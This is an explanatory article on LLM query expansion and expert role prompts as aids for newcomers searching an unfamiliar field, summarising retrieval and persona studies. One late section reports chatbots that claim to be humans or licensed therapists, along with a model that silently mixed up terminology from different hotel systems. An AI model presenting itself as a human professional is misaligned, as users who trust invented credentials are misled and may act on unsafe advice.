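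The pattern had exceptions. When HyDE searched for evidence on FEVER, its nDCG@5 on unmatched claims was higher than Contriever's overall score for five of the seven models. An unmatched passage is also not necessarily false, because it may contain true statements that the annotators did not record as evidence.

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*. They had a language model answer each query, grouped the queries by whether the answer was right, and measured how much expansion changed the score in each group. The results below are for GPT-3.5 and BM25 on MS MARCO, a large set of web-search questions.

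| What the model added or changed | Change in nDCG@10 when it lacked the knowledge | Change when it had the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Added a passage (Query2doc) | −0.55 | +5.20 |
| Added keywords | −0.87 | +2.59 |
| Paraphrased the query | +0.07 | +1.81 |

Passages helped a lot when the model knew the answer and made almost no difference when it did not. BM25 alone scored 24.8 on the queries the model could not answer and 22.0 on those it could, so the unfamiliar queries were not harder here. Paraphrasing helped less, but it was the only method that did not lower the score on unfamiliar queries. Abe and colleagues suggest that rewording a question takes less knowledge than answering it.

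The pattern did not hold everywhere. With a small Llama model and BM25, Query2doc gained 7.4 points on Natural Questions when the model lacked the knowledge and 9.4 when it had it. On TriviaQA, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9. For both sets, Abe and colleagues counted a question as known only if the model's answer matched the reference answer exactly, so the unfamiliar group may include questions that the model answered correctly in other words. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the gain was slightly larger without the knowledge (1.6 points against 1.1).

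On MS MARCO, adding keywords or a passage without the knowledge improved results for "how" questions but not for questions that began with "what" or "who". An answer to a "who" question usually contains a name, and a wrong name leads BM25 to the wrong documents, as the false memory of Tom Hanks did. A passage on how to remove a stain can describe the wrong method and still contain the words "stain", "fabric" and "detergent".

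If a model adds the wrong name to a query, a name that exists can do more harm than an invented one. BM25 scores documents by the query words they contain, so an invented word that appears in no document doesn't change the ranking. With a dense retriever, an invented name can also do harm, because the encoder produces a vector for any text.

### Queries with several meanings

The formula for HyDE assumes that a query has one meaning, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, but "white fuzz on basement wall" has at least two, mold and efflorescence. Suppose a model writes six passages about mold and two about efflorescence, and the vectors for the two subjects are perpendicular and of length 1. If we leave out the query itself, the average is three quarters mold and one quarter efflorescence, so a typical page about mold scores 0.75 and a typical page about efflorescence scores 0.25. If the collection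 has a few hundred pages about mold, they fill the top of the list, and the homeowner may never see the other explanation.

Abe and colleagues found this kind of loss with real web searches from TREC. They treated queries with four or more subtopics as highly ambiguous. Adding a Llama model's passages to these queries raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 13.6 points but lowered its recall@100 from 58.8 to 44.9 percent. For less ambiguous queries, recall fell by only 5.4 points. The top 10 results were better, but the top 100 included fewer of the relevant pages. This helps someone who wants one decent page about the most likely meaning, but not someone who meant something else or a medical reviewer who needs every trial of a drug.

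They also tested queries with names shared by several people or things, and ranked the meanings by how many views their Wikipedia pages received. Expansion generally helped, or at least did no harm, for the most popular meanings, but the benefit shrank for rarer ones. Paraphrasing with BM25 was again the exception and helped at every level of popularity. On a third set, AmbigQA, expansion with BM25 raised recall by 13.1 points for ambiguous queries and 16.6 for the others. Abe and colleagues point out that only 23 percent of that set's ambiguous queries are unclear about which person or thing they refer to. Most are unclear about something like the date, and the relevant pages for different dates are probably similar.

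The popular meaning is often the wrong one in a specialist field. *Ruling Out to Rule In* raises this problem for medical diagnosis, where several diseases can share the same symptoms and an expanded query can name a plausible but incorrect one. *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2024) separates expansion from disambiguation, in which the system clarifies what the person means before it searches. The homeowner could do this by asking the chatbot for several possible causes and searching for each separately.

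### Strong search systems have more to lose

HyDE's large improvement came with a retriever that did worse than BM25 on its own. *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (Weller, Lo and colleagues, 2023) covered 11 expansion techniques, 12 datasets and 24 retrieval models. The gains from expansion shrank as the retriever improved, and eventually turned into losses. On DL19, HyDE raised the score of DPR, an older dense retriever, from 38.4 to 57.2, and that of the trained version of Contriever from 62.3 to 71.6. But it lowered the score of MonoT5-3B, a large model that reads the query and a document together and scores the pair, from 71.7 to 67.7.

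A good retriever has less room to improve, which would explain a smaller gain but not a loss. Weller and colleagues suggest that the losses occur because the added text blurs the distinction between the best documents and others on the same subject. MonoT5-3B can already match a page about salts to a question about white deposits. Adding sentences about humidity and paint to the query can make it rank other pages higher.

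Weller and colleagues also tested HyDE on long descriptions of half-remembered things, where it cut MonoT5-3B's score from 39.5 to 12.7. The score probably fell because the language model had to guess what the person was remembering before writing about it, and a wrong guess produces a detailed description of something else. A different technique, in which the model added terms from documents that a first search had found, raised the score to 45.9. They recommend expansion for weak retrievers and for searches whose format differs greatly from what the retriever trained on, such as very long queries.

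Wang and colleagues had reported gains even with strong dense retrievers, for example from 71.4 to 72.9 on DL19. But they trained those retrievers on expanded queries, so the retrievers had a chance to learn how much weight to give the added text. Weller and colleagues used retrievers that had not been trained on expanded queries.

### Filtering out unsupported words

If false or irrelevant words cause the losses, filtering them out should help. *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari, 2026) describes such a filter. A model writes several texts for a query and for versions of the query with parts removed or rearranged. The filter favors words that occur in the top results for the original query. It penalizes words that are missing from those results but that the model keeps producing even when the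 query changes. It also drops words that appear in too few of the texts.

They tested the filter with BM25 and with SPLADE, a stronger sparse retriever that learned from examples which related words to add and how much weight to give each. These are the nDCG@10 scores on DL19 and DL20, the same track's questions from 2020.

| Questions and retriever | Original query | Query2doc | Filtered words |
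|---|---|---|---|
| DL19, BM25 | 50.6 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| DL19, SPLADE | 73.1 | 58.5 | 69.5 |
| DL20, BM25 | 48.0 | 60.4 | 53.4 |
| DL20, SPLADE | 72.0 | 64.1 | 61.3 |

Query2doc helped BM25 and hurt SPLADE, as the findings of Weller and colleagues would predict. Jaiswal and colleagues report that their filter reduced the number of unsupported words from 27.8 per query with Query2doc to 4.3, at no measurable cost in ranking quality. (Their figures for the share of unsupported words and the total number of words give 4.8 when multiplied.)

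The claim about ranking quality rests on four other datasets taken together, where the filtered queries scored 40.3, Query2doc 41.1 and the original queries 41.0. Query2doc had therefore brought almost no improvement there for the filter to lose. With BM25, Query2doc brought a large improvement on DL19, and filtering lost about a third of it. On DL20, filtering lost more than half of the gain. With SPLADE, filtering avoided most of the drop that Query2doc caused on DL19 but scored slightly lower than Query2doc on DL20.

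Jaiswal and colleagues call a word unsupported if none of the documents that assessors judged relevant to the query supports it. A true statement can therefore count as unsupported because it uses different vocabulary from those documents or includes a fact they leave out. The wrong year in the passage about *Monk*, on the other hand, would count as supported if a relevant page mentioned 2002 for some other reason.

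This measure depends heavily on the number of relevant documents. With BM25, 19 percent of Query2doc's added words were unsupported on DL19, where assessors had found over 200 relevant passages for the average question. On FiQA, a set of financial questions with fewer than three relevant documents each, 62 percent were unsupported. Much of the difference probably comes from FiQA having so few relevant documents in which a word could appear, though the model may also know less about finance.

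Jaiswal and colleagues did not test the parts of their filter separately, so it is unclear why it worked when it did. It added about 10 words per query, compared with 43 for Query2doc. Fewer added words affect the search less, whether they are true or false, and this alone could explain why both the gains and the losses shrank on DL19.

This sort of filter has another drawback for newcomers. If the homeowner's original query returns only pages about mold, the word "efflorescence" won't appear in the results, so a filter that requires every word to appear there would remove the one word the homeowner needed.

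### The same text can help or harm

Sun and Surdeanu (2026), in *Query Expansion Is More Than Generation*, separated the quality of the generated text from the way a search uses it. They had a language model write one text per query with each of four methods, including HyDE and Query2doc. They then used the same texts in different ways with the same dense retriever.

Over 14 varied datasets, the retriever averaged an nDCG@10 of 53.9 with the original queries. The average fell to 48.9 when the HyDE passage replaced the query, but was 54.9 when the search vector was 85 percent query and 15 percent passage. Both methods used the same passages, including any false statements in them. On a separate set of queries, Sun and Surdeanu tried 72 ways of joining the query and passage into one text before encoding, but the best one for HyDE reached only 51.2.

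Their method, AnchorQE, gives the passage a fixed share $\alpha$ of the influence. If $q$ is the query's vector and $z$ is the passage's, both of length 1, it searches with

$$(1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\, z,$$

rescaled to length 1. Suppose that the query favors a good document over a bad one by a margin $m_q$, and that a misleading passage favors the bad one by $m_z$. The bad document moves ahead only if

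$$m_z > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, m_q .$$

With $\alpha = 0.15$, the passage's preference has to be more than 5.7 times as strong as the query's to outweigh it. With equal weights, it only has to be stronger. HyDE's original formula gives the query even less influence. If the model writes eight passages, the query makes up one ninth of the average.

One test question asked for an actor who appeared in *Arrival* and received a nomination for *The Town*. The correct answer is Jeremy Renner, but the model wrote "John David Washington". Searching with this name alone reduced nDCG@10 from 92.0 to 0, because the retriever searched for pages about the wrong man. With the name weighted at 15 percent, the score stayed at 92.0.

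Giving the text so little influence limits the improvement when the text is right. For a question about India's standard meridian, the original query scored 0. The model's keywords included the correct longitude, 82.5 degrees east, and Query2doc-style methods that gave such text more influence could reach the full score of 100. With the text's weight at 15 percent, the search reached only 33.3. A program can't weight correct text more heavily than false text unless it can tell them apart, and Sun and Surdeanu's method uses one weight for a whole series of queries.

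They also developed a version that sets the weight automatically from the first eight queries in a series. With HyDE's passages, this version improved results for 7,096 of 60,226 queries compared with using the original query alone, worsened them for 4,791 and left the rest unchanged.

These experiments help reconcile the earlier results. In HyDE's first test, Contriever could do little with the original query, so replacing it lost little, and text from a model with relevant knowledge could add a lot. SPLADE and MonoT5-3B could already get good results from the original query, and the added text obscured it. Generated text can contribute more when the model is able to answer the query correctly, but if the text is wrong, it can do more damage the more weight it has in the search.

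Even on a good search engine, a newcomer's query often resembles the first case because it uses the wrong words. Expansion probably helps someone who types "white fuzz on basement wall" more than someone who knows to type "efflorescence". But in a very small field, the model is less likely to produce the terms a newcomer needs.

Recent systems limit the risk by keeping the original query in use. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system for biomedical questions that can use HyDE for its dense retriever while BM25 searches with the person's own words. A false passage can then affect only one of the two searches. *AstroGenesis* (2026), on an assistant for astrophysicists, reports that HyDE made the ranking significantly worse when the task was to find one particular paper, but brought more of the right papers into the pool of candidates when the task was to find several. The developers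 chose to search for passages with the unexpanded query, but they suggest that expansion may still help find candidates. Someone searching by hand can do both by running the original query and the model's version separately and checking both lists of results.

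## Asking the model to answer as an expert

The homeowner could also write, "You are a mason. What is the white fuzz on my basement wall?" This is a role prompt, an instruction to answer as a given kind of person. Researchers often call the role a persona. A role prompt makes a profession's words, concerns and format more likely to appear in the answer, but it doesn't add documents to the conversation or train the model further. Role prompts can help a newcomer who wants the profession's vocabulary, but most tests have found that they don't make factual answers more accurate.

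### What a role prompt changes

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes everything a chatbot writes as a kind of role play. A role prompt adds a few words describing the role to the text that the model continues. If the model has learned well from its training data, the most plausible continuation is what people would expect from someone who fits that description.

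Some made-up numbers show how this can bring out a technical term. Suppose that masons wrote a tenth of the texts about white fuzz on walls, that 80 percent of their texts use the word "efflorescence", and that 10 percent of the other texts do. A model that imitates the whole mixture uses the word with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.17.$$

If the role prompt makes the model imitate only the masons, the probability rises to 0.8, because the training text already linked masons with the word. The prompt also raises the probability of everything else masons often write, including advice about sealers that may not suit this wall.

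A role-played expert can give a wrong answer that still fits the role. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it may name France, as a knowledgeable person would have in 2018. Repeating a question can expose an invented answer, as when a model gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, but it probably won't expose this error, because the model is likely to name France every time.

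Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before fine-tuning, and were unsure how well their description fits fine-tuned models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that it still fits quite well. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. They are unsure how complete this account is.

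In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters inside three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They had each model play 275 roles, using five prompts per role and 240 questions. While a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Lu and colleagues averaged these numbers over the answers in each role to get a vector for that role, then found the directions in which the vectors differed most.

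In all three models that Lu and colleagues studied, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles like evaluator and consultant. The ordinary assistant was almost at the consultant's end, and lawyers and researchers were near it. A model told to be a lawyer typically still called itself a language model while offering legal help. "You are a lawyer" therefore seems to change a chatbot much less than "You are a pirate". This may partly explain why expert roles have little effect on accuracy, although the study measured which character a model was playing, not what it could recall.

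### Getting a profession's vocabulary

*Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (Šekrst and Kovačić, 2026) tested how well chatbots correct biotechnology students' English. Five of the test sentences were grammatical but used everyday words instead of technical terms. In one, the red of tomatoes came from a "fat-liking colored substance" that protects against "heart and blood vessel diseases". A specialist would write "lipophilic pigment" and "cardiovascular diseases".

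GPT-4o supplied 4 of the 18 technical terms the teachers wanted when the prompt only asked it to find, correct and explain errors. It supplied 17 when the prompt also named the discipline (food science), the topic (lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes) and the expected register. The paper elsewhere gives the number of target terms as 19, and one table lists only 2 supplied under the general prompt, but the gain is large on any of these counts.

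GPT-4o could evidently produce most of these terms, but it needed a prompt that called for them. The sentences contained no grammatical mistakes, so it may have treated them as already correct under the general prompt. The longer prompt made it clear that terminology mattered, but it also included at least one of the target terms, "lycopene". Šekrst and Kovačić added the discipline, the topic and the register together, so their test doesn't show how much each contributed.

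An instructor who knew the field wrote the longer prompt, which seriously limits how well the method works for newcomers. The homeowner, for example, doesn't know that the question belongs to masonry. If they suspect mold and write "You are a mold inspector", the role makes the words "spores" and "mildew" more likely in the answer and "efflorescence" less likely. It would be safer to ask first which trades deal with white growth on brick, and then to have the model answer the original question as an expert in each trade.

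A better model can also make up for a vague prompt. With the general request, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each supplied 15 of 19 terms, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied 5. All three corrected the grammar almost perfectly, so a user who judged them by those corrections would not have noticed the difference in terms.

A program can choose the role too. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for 38 expert roles, such as cardiologist and corporate lawyer. A dense retriever picked the roles closest to the user's question, a Gemini model chose one of them, and GPT-4o mini answered in that role. The researchers compared this with three simpler methods on 1,140 open-ended questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, blind to the method used.

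| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Role picked by the retriever | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Role picked by the retriever and Gemini | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost the same because answers in a role gained about as much in depth as they lost in clarity. They were longer and had more specialist terms and caveats. The best-chosen roles did slightly better than no role on questions that asked for advice (4.40 against 4.38), but worse on those that asked for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). A newcomer looking for search terms may welcome the extra jargon, but one who wants to understand how salts get into brick is probably better off with no role, or with the role of a teacher.

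A language model assigned the scores, and language models used as judges tend to favor longer answers. Some of the gain in depth may therefore reflect length alone.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real requests in which users had assigned a role and made a second version of each without the role. Eight models answered both versions, and a judge model scored the answers against the same checklist. Most models showed more expert depth when given the role, and the gain remained after the researchers adjusted for length. Three human annotators scored a sample of the answers and agreed well with the judge on depth.

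One user asked for a framework and Python code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction method. When the words "as a data scientist" were added, it recommended SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of rare cases, and SHAP, which helps explain a model's predictions. The score for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The answer also included advice on when doctors should be careful with fluids and when they should consider drugs that raise blood pressure. A newcomer can easily look up SMOTE and SHAP, but treating a patient based on the same answer would be reckless.

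### Does the expert get more answers right?

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on open models from four families, using 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test that covers subjects from law to medicine. No role was significantly more accurate than asking the question with no role, and some were less accurate. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't.

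Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose a lot when they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. Picking this way would raise accuracy even if the roles guessed at random, so the rise doesn't show that every question has a right expert for the user to find. If ten people guess at random on a question with four options, at least one is right with probability $1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$, but nobody could have said beforehand which one. The roles' answers were not independent guesses, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly. Still, the methods that Zheng and colleagues tried for choosing a role in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

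These models are now old, but a later study of more capable ones found much the same. In *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton School's AI research group, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models difficult science, engineering and law questions from two tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Roles that matched the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions, made no significant difference to accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling a model to answer as a layperson or a small child generally lowered its accuracy. One would expect this if a role can only select from what the model has learned, since a model can easily imitate a child's wrong answer but needs the knowledge to give an expert's right one.

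In some tests, expert roles reduced accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports an accuracy on MMLU of 71.6 percent without a role, 68.0 percent with a minimal description of an expert, and 66.3 percent with a long one. In one example, a small Mistral model had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly excluded only a double one and gave 35/36. In the role of a mathematics expert, it wrongly counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" with a total below 3.

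Hu and colleagues speculate that the description puts the model into a mode of following instructions that interferes with recalling facts. They also found that models trained to reason step by step did better at reasoning, coding and science when given any role. A random role helped about as much as an expert one, so the gains seem to come from the longer prompt.

Two medical studies reached different results. One, *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025), compared seven medical roles, from medical student to surgeon, across six models and found no significant improvement in accuracy. If models do equally well as "expert doctor" and "medical student", the role probably changes little beyond the style of the answer.

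In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects. They asked five medical models whether patients should stay at home, see a regular doctor or seek emergency care. The patients were 1,466 emergency cases with a suspected stroke or ministroke and 201 routine cases. Telling the models to act as an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on the routine ones.

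The role seems to have shifted the models toward certain answers. A model that simply answered "emergency" more often would do better on the first group and worse on the second, without getting any better at telling the cases apart. Abdullahi and colleagues likewise describe the role as a prior, meaning a leaning that the model has before it processes the details of a case. A newcomer's choice of role can therefore decide the answer. Asking the model to answer as an emergency physician may help someone who is having a stroke, but it also biases the model toward treating a mild headache as an emergency.

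The effects of adjectives were less predictable. With the largest model, a "cautious" emergency physician sent more patients to emergency care than a "bold" one, but with two of the other models the "cautious" physician sent fewer.

*Principled Personas* (2025) reports more favorable results. Expert roles often improved performance or made no difference, and only occasionally lowered it. But irrelevant details such as a name or a color frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. Inventing a life story for the expert therefore has no benefit, and a user who wants the most accurate answer to a factual question can usually leave the role out.

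### More detail, and more of it unsupported

An expert's answer normally contains figures, names and references, so an imitation of one will too. Ji and colleagues had their judge model look for specific claims of this kind that the conversation didn't support. They also gave the models simple rules that a program could check, such as a ban on commas or an exact number of sentences. The table shows the change, in percentage points, when they added a role. A negative number in the third column means more unsupported detail.

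| Model | Expert depth | Avoiding unsupported detail | Following exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −0.7 | −28.9 |

The changes in unsupported detail are small, and they disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for the length of the answers. A role seems to add unsupported claims mainly by making the model write more. Asking a role-played mason for only a list of five terms should therefore avoid much of the problem, if the model follows the instruction. But the last column shows that models follow instructions less reliably in a role.

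This last result appears to contradict Hu and colleagues, who found that roles made models better at matching a requested format and tone, but the two groups measured different things. Hu and colleagues had a language model rate the whole answer, and it gave a higher mark to an email with a subject line and numbered points. Ji and colleagues used a program to check whether the answer broke a rule, such as a ban on commas, so an answer that looked professional could still fail.

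In the largest Qwen model's role-played answers, the judge found 321 cases of unsupported detail. About a third were statistics, a quarter were names of people, institutions and the like, and others were citations and web addresses. Ji and colleagues didn't check these claims against outside sources, so some may be true, but Kalai and colleagues' argument gives most reason to doubt one-off details like these.

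### Working with a role-played expert

In *Don't overestimate domain knowledge* (2026), the software architect Oskar Dudycz describes using Claude Opus as a sparring partner in place of a hotel expert. He had once built a hotel system and wanted to refresh his memory before a workshop. He asked the model how hotels check out a guest and had it consult the documentation of several booking systems.

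Dudycz got plenty of vocabulary from Claude. It called a hotel a "property" and a guest's bill a "folio", as hotel staff do. But Claude took much of this from OPERA, an Oracle product that dominates the industry and whose documentation is widely available. When Dudycz objected to a term, Claude offered him another from OPERA. It also combined one system's terms with the workings of another, without saying so.

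The worst error involved the word "drain". Cashiers talk about draining the interfaces when they check that no charges are outstanding, and Claude turned this into a command that the software should run before checkout. According to Dudycz, a modern system collects charges throughout the stay, so it has no separate draining step. A newcomer who looked up the phrase might have found real cashiers using it and concluded that the command was real too. Dudycz noticed the error because he had built such a system.

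He still recommends language models for getting an overview of an unfamiliar field, learning some of its language and finding questions to ask. He points out that human experts also mix habits and jargon into their explanations, but that one can find out where a person's biases come from. A newcomer could at least ask the model to keep each system's terms separate and identify which product or standard uses each one, then check that product's documentation.

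Terence Tao used a role to get ideas instead of terms. In 2023, he found an unsolved question on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians ask one another about research problems, and consulted GPT-4 before he had a solution. He expected nonsense if he asked for the answer directly. So he had GPT-4 play a collaborator and suggest strategies. It suggested eight, and one of them, generating functions, turned out to work. (A generating function packs a sequence of numbers into a single formula, as the coefficients of a power series.)

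Tao wrote that he would probably have tried generating functions eventually, and that GPT-4 had been only slightly helpful. He did the actual work with algebra software and by hand. The expert role let him ask for a list of standard methods, which GPT-4 could supply because such a list is much easier to produce than a correct proof. It still took a mathematician to see which of the eight methods were worth trying, and a student with the same list might have spent a week on the wrong one.

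### Simulated experts who search the web

In these examples, a person had to judge what the role-played expert produced. STORM, a research system from Stanford University, uses role play to come up with questions and gets the answers from web pages. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*. It maps a topic in four steps:

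1. The program finds Wikipedia articles on similar topics, and a language model uses their tables of contents to work out several perspectives. For a building material, these might be its chemistry, its history and its repair.
2. For each perspective, the model plays a writer who interviews an expert on the topic.
3. The model turns each of the writer's questions into search queries, and composes the expert's reply from the pages it finds. The next question builds on that reply.
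4. The model makes an outline from the conversations and what it already has from training, then writes an article with references.

The perspectives help when people can't specify what they are missing, a difficulty Belkin and colleagues described. A homeowner who has never heard of salt damage won't ask about it, but a simulated writer interested in building repair might.

Shao and colleagues had experienced Wikipedia editors compare STORM's articles with those of a simpler system that also searched the web and wrote from an outline. The share of articles the editors considered well organized was 25 percentage points higher with STORM, and the share they considered broad in coverage was 10 points higher. The editors also noticed that some articles carried over the bias of their web sources and some connected unrelated facts. The second fault resembles the merged hotel systems. All the facts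 in such an article can come from real pages while the connections between them are invented.

*Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) presents Co-STORM, a successor to STORM that lets the user join the conversation. Several simulated experts with different perspectives discuss the topic using search results, and a simulated moderator asks questions based on material that the program has found but nobody has discussed yet. The user can read along or steer the discussion with a question, and a mind map shows what has come up. In a small trial, 70 percent of the participants preferred Co-STORM to a search engine, and 78 percent preferred it to a chatbot that searched the web. These preferences don't show how much the participants learned or whether what they learned was correct.

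### When the role becomes a claim to be a professional

A person who writes "You are a mason" knows that no mason is answering, but a chatbot that presents itself as a professional can mislead someone who didn't ask for the role or has forgotten that it is one.

Ordinary chatbots sometimes describe themselves as human even when no one has asked them to play a role. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it would deliver products in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. They attribute this to the human characters in the training text. Human experts in stories and interviews usually have careers, so a model that imitates one convincingly may claim to have a career too.

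Lu and colleagues caused this deliberately. While Qwen 3 32B was playing a debugger, they shifted the numbers inside it away from the assistant's end of the main direction. Before the shift, its responses identified it as Qwen, a language model. Afterwards, they identified it as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The shift had not made it any better at finding bugs. A reader who trusted its answer because of that experience would have been relying on a detail of the character. Confident wording can have a similar effect.

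In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's chatbot platform. Users of these services can create characters for others to talk to, and according to the complaint, some of the characters claimed to be licensed therapists.

Several states passed laws on the subject that year. Nevada prohibited companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care. Illinois banned therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, covers health care more broadly. It forbids developers and operators of AI systems to use titles, letters or phrases that imply the advice comes from a licensed person, and it lets the state's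 professional licensing boards enforce the ban.

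## When a wrong suggestion costs little

A chatbot doesn't have to be a qualified expert to suggest search terms. If it gives the homeowner eight possible names for the white fuzz and seven are wrong, the eighth can still lead to the right building guides. An answer that the homeowner acts on without checking has to be much more reliable, because one wrong statement, such as the advice about the sealer, can ruin the wall.

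### One right name or twenty right claims

If a model offers $k$ candidates and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If eight candidates each have an independent 20 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 83 percent. An answer that rests on $n$ claims is wholly right only if every claim is right, which has probability $p^n$ if each claim is independently right with probability $p$. For twenty claims that are each right 95 percent of the time, that probability is 36 percent. To raise it to 83 percent, the model would have to get each claim right about 99 percent of the time.

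In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best model answered 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but when the models had to write out their answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The two scores measure different things, and a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among the options. But a written answer also contains more statements that can be wrong.

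The 83 percent figure for the list makes sense only if more than one name will do, because eight candidates at 20 percent contain 1.6 right names on average. Several names will often do for a newcomer, who might reach the same literature through "efflorescence", "salt weathering" or "soluble salts in masonry". The figure doesn't apply to a half-remembered film, which has only one title, because eight different titles can't each have a 20 percent chance of being the right one.

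The candidates are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that is weak on masonry will tend to get all of them wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives only an upper limit when the successes of repeated attempts are correlated. Suppose a model gets each name right 35 percent of the time in its strong fields and 5 percent of the time in its weak ones. If questions are split evenly between the two, the average is still 20 percent. But eight names now include a right one 97 percent of the time in the strong fields and 34 percent in the weak ones, or 65 percent overall.

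With these numbers, a series of wrong names also suggests that the model doesn't know the field. After eight wrong names, the chance that the ninth is right has fallen from 20 percent to about 6 percent. The homeowner would probably do better to describe the wall differently than to ask for more names.

When errors cluster in some answers, more of the long answers are wholly right. Suppose each answer makes 20 claims, and the claims are right 99 percent of the time in half of the answers and 91 percent in the other half. The average is still 95 percent, but 48 percent of the answers are wholly right, compared with 36 percent if every claim had the same 95 percent chance. The effect can be much larger. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) describes a test in which 16 models each ran five times on 99 coding problems. Raising a model's average success rate to the fifth power gave a figure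 about 34 percentage points away from the share of problems it solved every time. That calculation treats all the problems as equally hard, but a model may solve some of them every time and others never. Claims in an answer may cluster in the same way, though a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

If two chatbots both call the fuzz mold, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices would agree 33 percent of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when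 they came from different companies.

### Easier to check than to find

Even when a list includes the right name, the user still has to pick it out. Bay and Yearick show this difficulty with data from a small Llama model that attempted 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. At least one attempt was right for 88 percent of the problems, but the model's most common answer was right for only 45 percent. A user who can't check the answers would naturally choose the most common one. More attempts barely improved the accuracy of this method, because if the most common answer is wrong, they only make it more likely to remain the most common.

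With a good check, even a very unreliable source can help. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who identifies images correctly 50 percent of the time, with help from an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If the person can always recognize when the AI is right, and otherwise decides alone, they reach

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55 .$$

Someone who is right 80 percent of the time without the AI would be right 82 percent of the time with it. The gain is small, but the AI's many errors do no harm. This calculation leaves out the time the checks take.

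A language model can be useful despite wrong suggestions when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of factoring a product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a split second. Cook argues that an unreliable AI can be acceptable for tasks like this.

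The AI researcher Jason Wei gives more everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but a finished one is trivial to check. Some questions require a search through hundreds of websites, but a direct search is often enough to check a proposed answer. Fuzzy search resembles this last case. The homeowner could spend an evening getting from "white fuzz" to "efflorescence", but needs only a minute to look at photographs of efflorescence.

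Wei also lists tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years. A long chatbot answer is more like the essay than the sudoku. The homeowner can stop checking a list of names at the first one that fits, but has to check all twenty claims if an answer depends on them.

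A quick check is enough only if the errors that matter show up quickly, which makes one of Wei's examples doubtful. He writes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords. Similarly, the sealer may look fine on the day the homeowner applies it.

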